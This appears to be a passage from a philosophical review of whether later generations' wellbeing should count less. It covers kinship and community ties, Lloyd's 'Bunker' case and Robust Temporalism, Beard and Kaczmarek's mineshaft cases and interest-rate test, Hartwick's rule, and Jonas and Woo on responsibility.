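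Mogensen answers with a case in which you can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Many people think this is permissible, but you would have a much stronger reason not to do it if the one were your own child. This shows that kinship can affect the morality of harm, which Parfit had denied. But the case only adds a reason not to harm our children. It doesn't show that we may harm strangers, or the fifteenth generation, in ways that we may not harm our children.

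Mogensen also points out that large policies change who is born. After a few centuries, everyone affected by a climate policy may owe their existence to it. Some philosophers hold that the policy can't have harmed these people, since they would never have lived without it. But even if that removes a special objection to harming them, it gives us no reason to care less about their suffering.

De-Shalit answers the objection best, because he holds that our duty not to cause death or enormous harm applies to every generation, however remote. But he has trouble separating what we owe to every generation from what we owe only to nearer ones. He thinks it absurd to ask people to share coal with someone living in 3993, yet he says we owe it to all future generations not to deplete natural resources.

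Riedener's argument from authenticity is weaker for harms than for benefits. We may be unable to appreciate schmusic, but we can understand why it would be bad for someone to die in agony from leaking waste. The argument from meaning may still apply, because such a death would be a remote effect of what we did. But a company that buries its waste in thin barrels to save money shows its carelessness no matter when the barrels leak.

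### When the numbers are very large

Partiality towards our own also seems to have limits when enough strangers are at stake. A father may save his son before two strangers, but perhaps not before a million. Discounting for kinship has a similar limit, because the weight given to each person stops falling after enough generations. Suppose the world's population stays constant for a million years, and each person's weight halves with every generation until it reaches 1/500 of a present person's. All future generations together would then count for about 68 times as much as the present one. If the weights kept halving, future generations together would count for only as much as the present one. Mogensen accepts that people today may therefore have to make very great sacrifices.

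He adds that most partiality is permitted but not required. A parent may buy their child an expensive present instead of buying a cheap one and giving the difference to children in extreme poverty. This in effect gives the parent's own child hundreds or thousands of times more weight than the children in poverty, but no parent is required to do this. Similarly, a generation that gave its remote descendants much more than the minimum weight would usually do nothing wrong.

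The large number of remote people is less of a problem for de-Shalit if we could only supply them with extra goods. But he also thinks we should try to relieve any distress we can foresee, and he compares our obligations to remote generations with those that many Westerners feel towards starving people in Somalia. If a cheap measure now could prevent a famine among billions of people in the year 3000, the lack of a shared community would hardly excuse us from taking it.

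Riedener imagines that a septillion (10^24) people might live in the future. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of helping them all would then be worth as much, in expectation, as helping a quadrillion people. If each future person counted a hundred thousand times less than a contemporary, that chance would still be worth as much as helping ten billion contemporaries. He therefore argues that contemporaries should sometimes come first however many future people are at stake. He thinks morality can't demand a life in which every choice of job, friend or cause depends on its effects in a million years, because such a life would be alienated from almost everything a person can value or influence.

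Riedener considers the reply that there might be a one-in-ten-thousand chance that people in the far future will live much as we do. We could then appreciate what makes their lives good, and the expected number of people helped would still be 100 billion. He doubts that our way of life is even that likely to last, and notes that the argument from meaning would apply to such people anyway.

But he also grants that directly saving a quadrillion contemporaries would outweigh almost anything else, presumably including much of the authenticity and meaning in our own lives. It is hard to see why authenticity and meaning should outweigh a quadrillion lives merely because those people are remote and unfamiliar. His argument is more convincing as a limit on how much of a life someone must devote to the far future, since a single large donation would not make anyone's life meaningless. It is also more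 convincing for individuals than for governments, which have no lives of their own that could become less authentic or meaningful. Yet his main example is the United States choosing between helping Ukraine and investing in AI safety.

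## Should care be shared out according to who is able to help?

Lloyd proposes a tie that, unlike kinship or community, would connect everyone who lives at about the same time. He introduces it with a case he calls Bunker. Betty will spend the rest of her life in a military bunker that houses two missiles. The smaller one will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the larger one will destroy another town in seventy years, when 6,000 people will live there. She can deactivate only one.

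Many of the people Lloyd has asked think Betty should save the 5,000. Agreeing with them means giving a death in seventy years less than five-sixths of the weight of a death this week. Lloyd doubts that they favor the nearer town just because they picture it more vividly, since both towns are full of strangers and we can stipulate that little will change in seventy years. He defends a view he calls Robust Temporalism, on which nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives. If he is right, Betty is required, not just allowed, to save the smaller number.

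### Sharing a burden with people close in time

Lloyd's explanation starts from an agent's region of moral concern, the part of space and time that she could physically affect from where and when she is. Betty can't change the past, and her effects can't travel faster than light. Physicists call this region a future light cone, because it widens with time in every direction at the speed of light. Lloyd points out that nobody can have a duty to influence something they can't affect, so the region contains every event that Betty might now be obliged to do something about.

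People in Town One five days from now will be able to affect almost everything that Betty can affect today, while people in Town Two in seventy years will be unable to change anything that happened in the decades in between. So Betty and the people of Town One share responsibility for many events that will be over before the people of Town Two could act. Lloyd thinks this shared responsibility is itself a relationship, and that it strengthens Betty's duty to help them, much as friendship or shared citizenship might.

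Like other relationships, this one changes over time, so an agent's duties may change in ways she can foresee. Lloyd compares her to a man setting up a charitable foundation to support a museum for the discoveries of his wife, an archaeologist. An oracle tells him that she will die in a few decades and that he will then marry a cancer researcher. He now has a reason to write a charter that forbids his later self to move the money to cancer research, although his later self will have good reason to want to. Lloyd thinks we can accept such reversals in a decent person, so we need not reject his view for producing them.

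He can also use this explanation to reply to Parfit's comparison of time with space. Suppose Betty could save one of two people at noon tomorrow, one next door and the other on another continent. She can reach both, so she can already affect everything that either could affect from noon onwards. Her overlap with each person is therefore that person's whole region, and the two regions are equally large because they start at the same moment. So the duty to save depends on distance in time but not on distance in space.

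Lloyd admits that he doesn't yet know how to define the degree of overlap, partly because spacetime may have no end. This gap is serious because the part of the universe we can reach shrinks very slowly. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates that a signal sent from Earth today could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. The expansion of space reduces this radius by about one light year every year and puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) puts the yearly loss at about one part in five billion. In the seventy years between the two missiles, the reachable universe will shrink by about one part in 70 million, but Betty needs a discount of at least a sixth to justify saving Town One.

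Lloyd claims only that duties get stronger as overlap increases, so he could reply that a tiny difference in overlap makes a large difference to duty, but he would then need to explain why. He could also measure overlap by human events instead of volume, but if humanity lasts a million years, seventy years of events is a very small part of what Betty and Town One have in common.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2024), in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, agree with Lloyd that concern should decline over time but doubt that overlapping regions explain why. They ask why he counts the burdens people could share instead of the ones they do share. Part of the answer is a case they call Bad Breakup. George and Jane have divorced and no longer owe each other anything as a couple, but they have the same duties to their two children, the children's dog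 and the maid. Jane and their daughter Judy are in a burning building, and George can save only one of them. He shares these duties with Jane and not with Judy, yet he should obviously save Judy. His duty as a father could outweigh a weaker tie to Jane, so the case is less decisive than it looks, but it does show that shared duties can't count for very much.

Counting possible burdens leads to a different problem. People alive today might have owned slaves, and they would have owed those slaves reparations. Later generations couldn't have shared this duty, because they can't act on the past. Beard and Kaczmarek find it absurd that a crime we might have committed together should strengthen our duties to one another, perhaps enough to outweigh real debts to the descendants of slaves. They accept that people who work together on a moral project owe each other something extra, even when the project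 takes several generations. But such a project, like de-Shalit's communities, may tie us more closely to people in 2200 than to outsiders today.

### The region of moral dependency

People may favour Town One because seventy years seems long enough for someone else to save Town Two. Lloyd's case rules out such a rescue, but in real life people alive later can usually do something about later harms. Beard and Kaczmarek build their own theory on this difference between present and future people.

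They pair the region of moral concern with a region of moral dependency, the part of space and time that could have affected how things are for a given person. This second region widens into the past, just as the region of concern widens into the future. Someone in 2200 can benefit from what people do in 2200, in 2100 or today, whereas we can benefit only from what people do today or did earlier. As time passes, regions of concern shrink and regions of dependency grow.

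Beard and Kaczmarek argue that people with larger regions of concern and smaller regions of dependency have less reason to care about the wellbeing of people with smaller regions of concern and larger regions of dependency. So earlier people have less reason to care about later people than about one another. They think this one principle explains several familiar reasons for discounting: later generations can draw on more accumulated resources, have fewer chances to deal with us as partners or friends, share fewer of our burdens, and depend on our actions for their existence.

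All this rests on the idea that spacetime is a resource people use, like land or money. A forester who plants oaks needs land and a century for them to grow. An earlier generation can start projects that a later one no longer has time for, though the later one inherits more from projects that others have started. People also need spacetime to form relationships with each other and to change the world around them.

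The size of a region is a poor measure of this advantage. By Ord's figures, people a century from now will be able to reach all but about one part in 50 million of what we can reach. Our advantage over them is that we can act during the hundred years in between. So the principle is more plausible if it concerns who can act and when, as Beard and Kaczmarek's own examples do, than if it compares volumes of spacetime.

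### The one-way tunnel

Time runs in only one direction, whereas people at the scene of an accident can usually move back and forth. To model time more closely, Beard and Kaczmarek imagine two collapsed mineshafts, A and B, joined by a tunnel so steep that miners can pass from A to B but not back. Each shaft contains some miners who need rescuing and others who can help. You are in A and can help one person in either shaft. Helpers from both shafts can reach the victims in B, but only those in A can reach the victims in A. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that you should care more about the victims in A, although all the lives are equally valuable.

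They appeal to the maxim that John Stuart Mill attributed to Jeremy Bentham, "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". They think it matters most that everyone receives an equal amount of care, not that each of us cares equally about everyone. If every helper treated all the victims alike, those in B would receive more care in total.

Suppose shafts A and B each have ten helpers and ten victims, each helper can work for one day, and the helpers in B stay in B. If the helpers in A split their time equally between the shafts, the victims in A get five days of help and those in B get fifteen. Each group gets ten days only if all the helpers in A stay in A. If B has thirty victims, there are twenty days of help for forty people, or half a day each. The helpers in A should then spend five of their ten days in B.

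These figures don't support a weight that falls steadily with time, because what the earlier group should give depends on how many people need help for each person who can provide it. If every future generation could look after itself as well as we can look after ourselves, equal care would require us to give nothing to the future, not even to the next generation. If there will be many victims and few helpers in 2500, it would require us to give the people living then a great deal. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude only that we should focus more on the present, but their standard of equal care doesn't determine how much more.

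Giving people equal care is also different from counting their wellbeing equally. Imagine two trapped miners, one who needs an hour of help to survive and one who needs three. If each gets two hours, the first has an hour to spare and the second dies. Someone who counted their wellbeing equally would give one hour to the first and three to the second. Care is valuable mainly for what it does for people, so it seems odd to want everyone to receive the same amount.

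An impartial helper, who gives every victim the same weight, would often stay in A anyway. If the miners in B are about to rescue everyone there, helping in B would make no difference, while helping in A would save a life. The tunnel case therefore shows that we should take account of what others will do, not that the people they can help should matter less to us.

In Bunker, the same reasoning favours Town Two. Only Betty can deactivate the missiles, so neither town has another possible rescuer, and she can't cite one as a reason to pass over the larger number of people. Beard and Kaczmarek think choices between preventing a smaller early catastrophe and preventing a larger later one, both otherwise inevitable, are too unlikely to matter in practice. More often, they say, only we can prevent the early catastrophe, while later people will have some chance of preventing the later one.

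### When there are many other helpers

In another of Beard and Kaczmarek's cases, either of two miners in shaft C can save a third, while in shaft D, 200 miners can each save one of 100 others. The miners in C could also go to D, but not the other way round. Both shafts have two potential rescuers for every victim, yet they think each rescuer's duty is stronger in C. If one rescuer refuses in C, only one other person can save the victim, whereas in D, 199 others remain, and 99 of them could refuse too without anyone dying.

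They offer two readings of this. On the weaker one, you need a better excuse for not helping in C, such as a greater danger to yourself, because the victim has so little chance of other help if you refuse. On the stronger one, the victim in C depends on you more directly, which is an additional reason to help. They think both readings support greater concern for people in the present, since only we can help them, while future people will have helpers of their own.

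But those helpers may do nothing. Suppose each of the other miners decides independently whether to help. The chance that your own help will save a life depends heavily on how willing they are:

| Chance that each other miner helps | Chance that your help saves someone in C | Chance that your help saves someone in D |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 60% | 99.8% |

In D, your help is almost certainly unnecessary if the others are a little more likely than not to help, but almost certainly needed, more so than in C, if they are a little less likely than not to help. So a large number of potential helpers can weaken your duty or strengthen it. Before relying on later generations to deal with a problem, we would need some idea of whether they will.

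Beard and Kaczmarek acknowledge this difficulty in a note. They ask what we should do if a crystal ball convinced us that future people could help the worse off among them but would not. They call it an important challenge and leave it for later work.

In *What is so special about our fellow countrymen?*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (1988) argues that special duties, such as a state's duties to its citizens, are general duties that we assign to particular agents so that they are carried out more effectively. In his view, special duties get all their moral force from the general duties, so the general duties can override them. For example, a lifeguard looks after her own stretch of beach because other lifeguards are watching the rest. If she sees that the next tower is empty and someone is drowning in front of it, the division of labour gives her no reason to stay where she is.

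We could likewise leave most of the problems of 2200 to the people of 2200, who will know more about them. But if we have good evidence that they won't or can't deal with a particular problem, it becomes our responsibility again, and we should give it full weight. Beard and Kaczmarek could accept this, but they would then have a rule for dividing work between generations instead of a reason to care less about later wellbeing.

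### The climbing miner and the interest rate

In their last case, a miner climbing out of a collapsed shaft passes many others who are trapped. She can help them more easily than anyone on the surface could, but Beard and Kaczmarek think it would still be wrong to expect her to rescue them all alone. She can reasonably ask people on the surface to come down and share the work, even if the rescue then takes more effort overall.

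Beard and Kaczmarek see the present generation as the climbing miner. Because we have more time ahead, we can often help later people with less effort than they would need to help themselves. If efficiency were all that mattered, the earliest generations would carry most of the burden for everyone after them. Beard and Kaczmarek add that later people are often richer. Wealthy Victorians would have had to make heavy sacrifices to help today's poor, whereas Jeff Bezos could do far more for them and remain very rich. It may be unfair to ask even Bezos to pay to reduce poverty in a future whose rich people will have much more than he has.

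They think it is fair to ask people today to bear a cost for the future only if the return exceeds the long-run interest rate. Otherwise, in their view, later generations would be exploiting the present one for its position in time. At 2% a year, one unit given up now must yield about 7 units in 100 years and about 20,000 in 500. At that rate, we needn't build a £1 million sea wall if its only benefit is to prevent £5 million of damage in a century, but if it would prevent £10 million, we can't complain that the cost is unfair.

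Beard and Kaczmarek choose the interest rate because it reflects how much people collectively think they gain by using resources over a longer time. They concede that this may be a prudential judgment rather than a moral one. I think this concession removes most of the support for the test. Borrowers and lenders settle on a rate by pursuing their own interests, and people not yet born have no say in it. The rate may also change for reasons unrelated to fairness. If it rises from 2% to 4%, the return required after 500 years goes from 20,000 units to about 330 million, although nobody's burden has increased. If it falls to zero, we must pay for anything that yields more than it costs, which is close to the demand that Kenneth Arrow rejected and that the test was supposed to limit.

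The test's result also depends on whether we apply it to goods or to wellbeing. Suppose the interest rate is 2% only because later people will be richer, with no pure time preference. About 7 units of goods in a century then do as much good as one unit now, so someone who gave all wellbeing equal weight would require the same sacrifices as Beard and Kaczmarek. If they mean the test to cover wellbeing, we would owe future people much less. We wouldn't have to put up with one migraine today unless it spared people more than 7 equally bad ones a century from now.

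The test also doesn't limit how much the present has to give up in total. It applies to one project at a time, so a generation with a thousand excellent opportunities would have to pay for all of them. Yet the climbing miner deserved help no matter how many people she could rescue efficiently. If the worry is about who pays, a government can sometimes spread the cost by borrowing for the sea wall and leaving part of the debt to the people it will protect, without giving their wellbeing any less weight.

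### Does discounting weaken the case for preventing extinction?

Beard and Kaczmarek deny that their view makes human extinction much less important. They grant that a pure time preference reduces our obligation to prevent it, but call the reduction relatively small and unimportant. They argue that this preference matters more for small improvements to an already long future. Their example is an argument they attribute to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that we should hurry to settle space because the wellbeing possible there is so vast that almost any sacrifice now would be worthwhile. Someone who discounts the future would worry less about settling space quickly and could put more effort into making sure that humanity has a future at all.

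They name no discount rate, so whether the reduction is small depends on what rate we try. Suppose extinction would happen now, and that humanity would otherwise go on producing the same wellbeing every year. The table compares the discounted value of an endless future with an undiscounted future of a million years. It measures the value of reducing the risk in time, as an equivalent amount of the whole world's present wellbeing:

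| Discount rate | Value of the whole future | Value of cutting the risk by 1 percentage point | Value of cutting it by one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 100 years | 1 year | 53 minutes |
| 0.1% a year | 1,000 years | 10 years | 9 hours |
| None, for a million years | 1,000,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 year |

At a discount rate of 1% a year, the future loses 99.99% of its undiscounted value. Even so, cutting the risk of extinction by a full percentage point would be worth a year of everyone's wellbeing, so a government could justify spending heavily on it for the sake of people alive now and the next few generations. In practice, the discount matters more for very small cuts in risk, because they are more likely to be worth less than other uses of the money. Completely removing a threat that would kill everyone in a thousand years would be worth less than two days of present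 wellbeing.

Beard and Kaczmarek's comparison with small improvements also depends on timing. If the future would otherwise be equally good every year, extinction in the year 3000 would be 10,000 times as bad as a permanent 0.01% loss of wellbeing starting that year. The discount rate doesn't change this ratio, because it shrinks both losses by the same proportion. Discounting makes preventing extinction relatively more important only when the extinction would come soon and the improvements late. That is true of the choice between surviving this century and settling distant galaxies sooner, but not of survival and improvement in general.

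Their theory gives them another reason to discount the future that extinction would prevent. They say we should be less concerned about later people partly because those people's existence depends on us. They cite a case by the economist Partha Dasgupta in which we can either save someone, who will then live 50 more happy years, or let that person die and create someone else who will have 50 equally happy years. Many people think we have more reason to save the existing person. Most of the people who would benefit from our preventing extinction are like the person we could create, because they will exist only if we succeed. So if dependence on us is a reason for less concern, it applies most strongly to the people whose future Beard and Kaczmarek want to protect.

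Lloyd expects discounting to matter for how donors should spend their money. Using figures from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, he supposes that $3,500 given to the Against Malaria Foundation saves one life. By the most optimistic estimate he cites, reducing the risk of extinction from biotechnology costs 10 cents per year of life, or $7 for a life of 70 years, so the same donation would add 500 lives in expectation. Nearly all of these would be in the remote future. If each counts for a little less than 1/500 of a life saved soon, the donor should give to the malaria charity, and Lloyd finds such a weight reasonably plausible. At the highest estimate he cites, $100 per year of life, the malaria charity would be the better choice even without discounting.

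His explanation of the discount fits this conclusion badly. The tie he describes holds only between moral agents (beings that can have duties), because only they have a region of moral concern. He accepts that nearness in time can't strengthen our duties to beings that aren't moral agents, which presumably include small children. But malaria mostly kills small children. On his account, we owe them only the general duty to save, which doesn't fade with time and is also all we owe people in the remote future. If that duty were as weak as he suggests, saving one adult stranger today would take priority over saving about 500 small children today, unless some other tie strengthened our duty to the children. That is much harder to believe than the claim that Betty should save the 6,000.

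Beard and Kaczmarek could make a better argument from their own mining cases. Later people can cure their own diseases and repair their own sea walls, but they can't prevent an extinction that happens before they are born. If humanity dies out in this century, nobody in shaft B will be there to help. Every future generation depends on us to prevent that extinction as completely as the victims in shaft A depend on the helpers there, so dividing the work according to who is able to help would give the task to us.

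## Does using more resources or having greater effects create a greater duty of care?

We may owe something to later people because we can help them and because of what we take from them or do to them. A generation that burns most of the world's oil seems to owe its successors more than one that hardly touches it, even if both could help them equally. Economists have worked out in some detail how much compensation the heavier user would owe. Philosophers disagree about whether the duty grows with how much people use, with their power to affect the future or with the harm they do, and some think it shrinks as the effects become more remote.

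### Paying for what we use up

Solow (1992), in *Almost Practical Step Toward Sustainability*, describes the use of oil and minerals as a trade with future generations. The present generation uses up some of a stock that nobody can replace. In exchange, it saves and invests so that its successors inherit more machines, buildings and knowledge. Solow thinks the present generation owes them investment equal in value to the resources it uses up. For countries that live by selling minerals, he writes, "the cardinal sin is not mining; it is consuming the rents from mining".

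Rent here is the value of a unit of the resource in production minus the cost of extracting one more unit. If a tonne of copper is worth $9,000 and the last tonne cost $6,000 to dig up, the rent is $3,000, and the country should invest that much for each tonne it extracts.

The economist John Hartwick turned this idea into a theorem. *Intergenerational Equity and the Investing of Rents from Exhaustible Resources* (Hartwick, 1976) considers an economy that makes a single product from capital, labour and a finite stock of minerals. If it uses the stock efficiently and always invests exactly its mineral rents, consumption per person stays constant. Economists call this Hartwick's rule and usually cite the version he published in 1977. In that version, as quoted in *Rawlsian Investment Rules for "Intergenerational Equity"*, each generation "converts exhaustible resources into machines" and lives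 off what the machines and its own labour produce.

Solow had studied the same kind of economy in 1974, applying John Rawls's principle, which favours the worst-off members of society, to generations. On that principle, no generation should save to make its successors richer than itself or leave them poorer. The best plan is therefore the highest constant level of consumption that the economy can keep up forever.

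In the simplest version, with a fixed number of workers, output is

Y = K^a × R^b,

where K is capital, R is the amount of the resource that people use each year, and a and b are fixed numbers. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas production function. Using 1% more of the resource raises output by b per cent, so if extraction costs nothing, the rents are always a share b of output. If b is 0.1, people must invest 10% of output and can consume the other 90%.

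Consumption is output minus investment, so it stays constant if both change by the same amount. F_K is the extra output from one more unit of capital, F_R is the extra output from one more unit of the resource, and R is the amount of the resource used. Under the rule, investment is I = R × F_R. Output changes by F_K × I because there is more capital, and by F_R × ΔR because people use less of the resource. Investment also changes by F_R × ΔR, and by a further R × ΔF_R because the resource becomes more valuable. If people use the resource efficiently, its value rises at the rate of return on capital (Hotelling's rule), so ΔF_R = F_K × F_R. That makes R × ΔF_R equal to F_K × I, so output and investment change by the same amount.

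Suppose a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, and the capital is worth three years' output at the start. Consumption is then the same in every row of this table:

| Year | Capital (start = 1) | Resource used that year (start = 1) | Share of the stock left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 30 | 2 | 1/8 | 25% |
| 60 | 3 | 1/27 | 11% |
| 270 | 10 | 1/1,000 | 1% |

The stock never runs out, because people need less and less of the resource as they accumulate capital.

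### When investment doesn't settle the debt

Asheim, Buchholz and Withagen (2002) explain in *The Hartwick Rule* that this result holds only if population and technology stay the same, people use the resource efficiently, and every generation follows the rule. In the Cobb-Douglas case, a must also be larger than b. Otherwise extra capital replaces so little of the resource that holding consumption constant would eventually use up any finite stock.

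Asheim and colleagues describe a generation that invests its rents, the correct share of output, but still consumes more than the economy can sustain. With the numbers above, consuming 10% more than the sustainable level initially requires about 2.6 times as much of the resource. The stock runs out in under nine years and production stops, even though people invest 10% of output throughout.

This can happen because heavy use makes each unit of the resource less valuable in current production. If people with the same capital use ten times as much of the resource, output rises by only 26%, and so does the investment the rule requires. The rule gives the right payment only if people are using the resource at the right speed.

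Prices can mislead people even when they use resources efficiently. Asheim and colleagues show that today's prices depend on the whole future, and that a natural resource is worth more now if people in the distant future will consume more. If those people will be poor because the generations in between overspend, the resource is worth less today, and the rule requires less investment to make up for using it. A generation therefore needs some idea of how its successors will behave to work out what it owes.

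Capital must also be able to replace the resource in production. Hamilton (1995), in *Sustainable development, the Hartwick rule and optimal growth*, finds that consumption declines if the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily producers can replace one input with another, is below 1. Asheim and colleagues reply to critics that such cases don't make the rule false, because it only describes what happens if people always invest their rents efficiently, and nobody can do that forever where constant consumption is impossible. But even if the rule is true, later people in such cases are just as poor.

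Solow accepts that some things are irreplaceable. He thinks nearly everyone would want to preserve Yosemite or the Lincoln Memorial for its own sake, but also that we couldn't and shouldn't leave everything as we found it. We want most resources for what they do, and something else can do it instead. He also concedes that clean air and wild places have no market price to start calculating from. The larger the irreplaceable share of what we use up, the less we can make up for it by investing, and the more our duty is to use less.

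### Why compensation might be owed as a matter of justice

Hartwick's theorem shows how to keep consumption constant but gives no reason to do so. The political philosopher Brian Barry gave one in his writings on energy and resource depletion. He argues that nobody made the oil and minerals in the ground, so people born earlier have no better claim to them than people born later. Since it would be pointless to forbid everyone to use them, Barry concludes that we may use them if we leave later people with at least the productive capacity they would have had without our depletion. He chooses productive capacity over wellbeing as the measure because what later people do with their opportunities is up to them.

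Barry's standard can require more than Solow's, which is that each generation should be able to live as well as its predecessors. Suppose new technology will make people in 2100 twice as rich as we are, but they would have been 2% richer still if we had used less oil. This easily meets Solow's standard, but on Barry's, taken literally, we still owe them the 2%. Solow himself leaves technological progress out of his argument because it "makes things too easy".

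On either version, the debt depends on the value of what a generation has used up. A generation that used up nothing would owe nothing on this ground, even if it could easily prevent a famine in 2300. So compensation can be only part of what people owe their successors.

### Responsibility and power

The philosopher Hans Jonas tied responsibility to power. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he argued that earlier moral philosophy could concentrate on how people treat those around them because the effects of their actions rarely reached much further. Nature as a whole seemed too large to damage. Modern technology has changed this. Its effects spread over the whole planet and accumulate over generations, and some are irreversible. Jonas thought that people have become responsible for the survival of humanity and the natural world because it now depends on what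 they do.

His model is a parent's responsibility for a newborn child. The child offers nothing in return and has made no agreement. It has a claim to care because it is helpless and the parent has power over it. Future people are in a similar position, so their inability to repay us doesn't weaken their claim.

On this view, a generation may have a great duty of care even if it has not used up or damaged anything. People who own enough nuclear weapons to end civilisation must be more careful than people armed with swords, even if they never fire one. Jonas adds that our power to change the world has outgrown our ability to predict the results. He therefore thinks we should give more weight to forecasts of bad outcomes than to forecasts of good ones when the future of humanity is at stake.

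It's less clear how fast the duty should grow. A parent who becomes twice as strong doesn't owe the child twice as much care. Extra strength adds to what the parent could be required to do, such as carrying the child out of a fire, but how much the parent has to do depends on what the child needs. Likewise, technological power gives us duties that medieval peasants couldn't have had, but it doesn't make our duties proportional to that power.

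### Harming people and failing to benefit them

Harming strangers is harder to justify than failing to help them, as Parfit's example of the nuclear test suggested. Lloyd applies this distinction to climate change, because someone who emits greenhouse gases harms later people rather than just failing to help them. A duty not to harm grows with the damage people cause, so a rich generation that pollutes very little would have a light duty, however much good it could do.

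This duty also limits what compensation can justify. Barry argued that doing good doesn't in general cancel out doing harm. Paying to straighten a dangerous road junction, and so saving two lives a year, wouldn't justify shooting one motorist a year. Solow suggests that we can sometimes treat environmental quality as a kind of capital, which pollution wears down and cleaning up restores. That seems acceptable for repairable mining damage to a landscape, but much less so for fatal cancers, which we could not make up for by leaving the victims' contemporaries better factories.

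Later people may owe their existence to the policy they would complain about, which is a difficulty for both principles. But we can still compare whoever will live in 2200 under a polluting policy with whoever would have lived then without it. Barry's standard makes sense if we read it as a claim about what each generation inherits, whoever its members are. A duty not to harm particular people is harder to interpret this way.

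Even those who accept such a duty may think it weakens with time. Lloyd reports that some people he has asked think the duty not to kill fades faster than the duty to save. Suppose we may kill one stranger today only if that saves at least 100 others. These people would allow an act that, 50 years from now, kills one stranger and saves 99 others. The killing and the saving are equally far away, so if both duties faded at the same rate, the minimum would still be 100. Lloyd leaves open whether these people are right.

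Their view oddly implies that a person who may not kill one to save 99 today could make the act permissible by arranging a 50-year delay, even though the same number of equally innocent people would die. It seems more likely that people picture a death in 50 years as the side effect of some policy rather than as a killing. Many of us judge side effects less severely than killings even when they happen straight away.

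### Does responsibility thin out with distance?

Woo (2013), in *Discounting for Epistemic Reasons*, defends a positive δ, the rate of pure time preference, by arguing that we are less responsible for effects we can't foresee. Our responsibility for effects on people in 2300 may also seem to shrink to almost nothing for a different reason, because those effects will pass through the choices of everyone who lives in between.

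Woo imagines calling in sick to work. A colleague has to do extra work, and Woo misses a meeting where he was due to give his boss, Margaret, a report. He doesn't know that she urgently needs it. She has to work late and miss a date with her partner, Rosa, and they quarrel. Woo is clearly responsible for his colleague's extra work, but much less so for the quarrel. If he had known about the date and how urgently Margaret needed the report, he would have been responsible for her stress and Rosa's disappointment too. His knowledge makes the difference, since Margaret's decision to stay late comes between his call and the quarrel in both versions.

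Woo concludes from this that we are less responsible for an effect the less probable we think it is, and that when we deliberate, it is rational to consider only the effects for which we are responsible. He then applies these principles to climate policy. Even if we knew exactly how the climate would change, we wouldn't know what sort of society it would affect. Humans might be extinct, live on other planets, or have uploaded their minds into computers. The further ahead we look, the less sure we are that today's policy will make any difference, so he thinks we should give its later effects less weight.

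Woo suggests choosing δ by estimating the probability of such upheavals over the next century and fitting an exponential curve to the estimates. Suppose the chance is 20% within 50 years and 36% within 100. The curve then falls by about 0.45% a year, which is higher than Stern's 0.1% because Stern considers only extinction. Effects 500 years away would count for about 11% as much as effects today. But Woo denies that anyone can give reliable probabilities so far ahead, so it's hard to see why we should trust the curve at 500 years.

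Broome objects that discounting makes judgments depend absurdly on when people make them. People living just before Caesar's wars would have had to count each death in the World Wars thousands of times less than a death in Caesar's campaigns, even though we can see that the World Wars were far worse. Woo replies that those people could only guess about the distant future, whereas we know about the past. He accepts that a being who knew everything would have no reason to discount. This is a fair answer to Broome, but it means Woo isn't defending the idea that later wellbeing matters less.

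Woo's principles also work badly for small risks to many people. Suppose a factory gives each of 10,000 people a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal cancer. Each person's death is very improbable, so the factory's owner might conclude that she isn't responsible for any of the deaths and ignore them all when deciding what to do. Yet she should expect about ten deaths. To avoid this result, Woo would have to apply his principle to the total harm rather than to each effect separately.

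Jonas and Woo draw nearly opposite conclusions from our inability to predict the effects of a powerful technology. Jonas thinks it should make us more cautious, while Woo thinks it makes us less responsible for those effects. Woo is more convincing about blame after the event, since few of us would blame the inventor of the refrigerator for unforeseeable damage to the ozone layer. Jonas is more convincing about what to do beforehand, especially when an act is irreversible. Woo partly agrees with him, accepting that we should find out more if we think doing so is quite likely to change our responsibility.

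People who act between us and the distant future still matter when they have duties of their own. Solow asks each generation to leave its successors a standard of living as good as its own and to look after the generation that follows "similarly". If our children inherit enough to pass on but spend it, our grandchildren's complaint is mainly against them. But our children's spending would be a poor excuse for us if we could easily have foreseen it and put the money out of their reach.

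### Using a tenth of the stock or a hundredth

Two possible present generations have the same capital, the same stock of an exhaustible resource and the same number of people coming after them, but one would use 10% of the stock and the other 1%. In the Cobb-Douglas economy with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the level of consumption that later people can sustain depends on S^0.1 × K^0.2, where S is the remaining stock and K is capital. To keep this product the same, the heavy users must leave 5.4% more capital than they inherited, and the light users 0.5% more.

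| What the duty depends on | Generation that uses 10% | Generation that uses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Value of what it uses up | Must leave 5.4% more capital | Must leave 0.5% more capital |
| Its power over the future | Same duty of caution | Same duty of caution |
| Harm it causes, if proportional to use | Ten times as much to avoid | A tenth as much to avoid |
| How well it can foresee the effects | Same reduction at each date | Same reduction at each date |

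If the users leave no extra capital, heavy use reduces the amount everyone later can consume by 1.2%, and light use reduces it by 0.1%. These losses are small because capital can largely substitute for the resource. If nothing could replace the resource, later people would have 10% less of it to share after heavy use, or 1% less after light use, and no investment could make up the difference.

Jonas's principle applies equally to the two generations, because either could have used up the whole stock. It gives both a reason for restraint, but it doesn't explain why the heavy users owe more once they have used their tenth. Foreseeability doesn't explain this either if both generations know the same amount. Halving the weight of effects in 2200 halves it for both, so the heavy users' effects are still about ten times as large.

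### Weight per person and total duty

Jonas holds that people whose power reaches further have more responsibility, whereas Beard and Kaczmarek hold that people who can affect more of the future have less reason to care about those who can affect less of it. Both claims can be true, though they seem to conflict, because Jonas's is about how much an agent owes in total and Beard and Kaczmarek's is about how much weight each person receives.

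Suppose a new technology lets a generation affect ten times as many people. The additional people are more remote, so the average weight the generation gives each person falls by half. If the effect on each person is the same size, the generation's total duty is 10 × 0.5 = 5 times as large as before. The total would shrink only if the average weight fell to less than a tenth of its earlier value.

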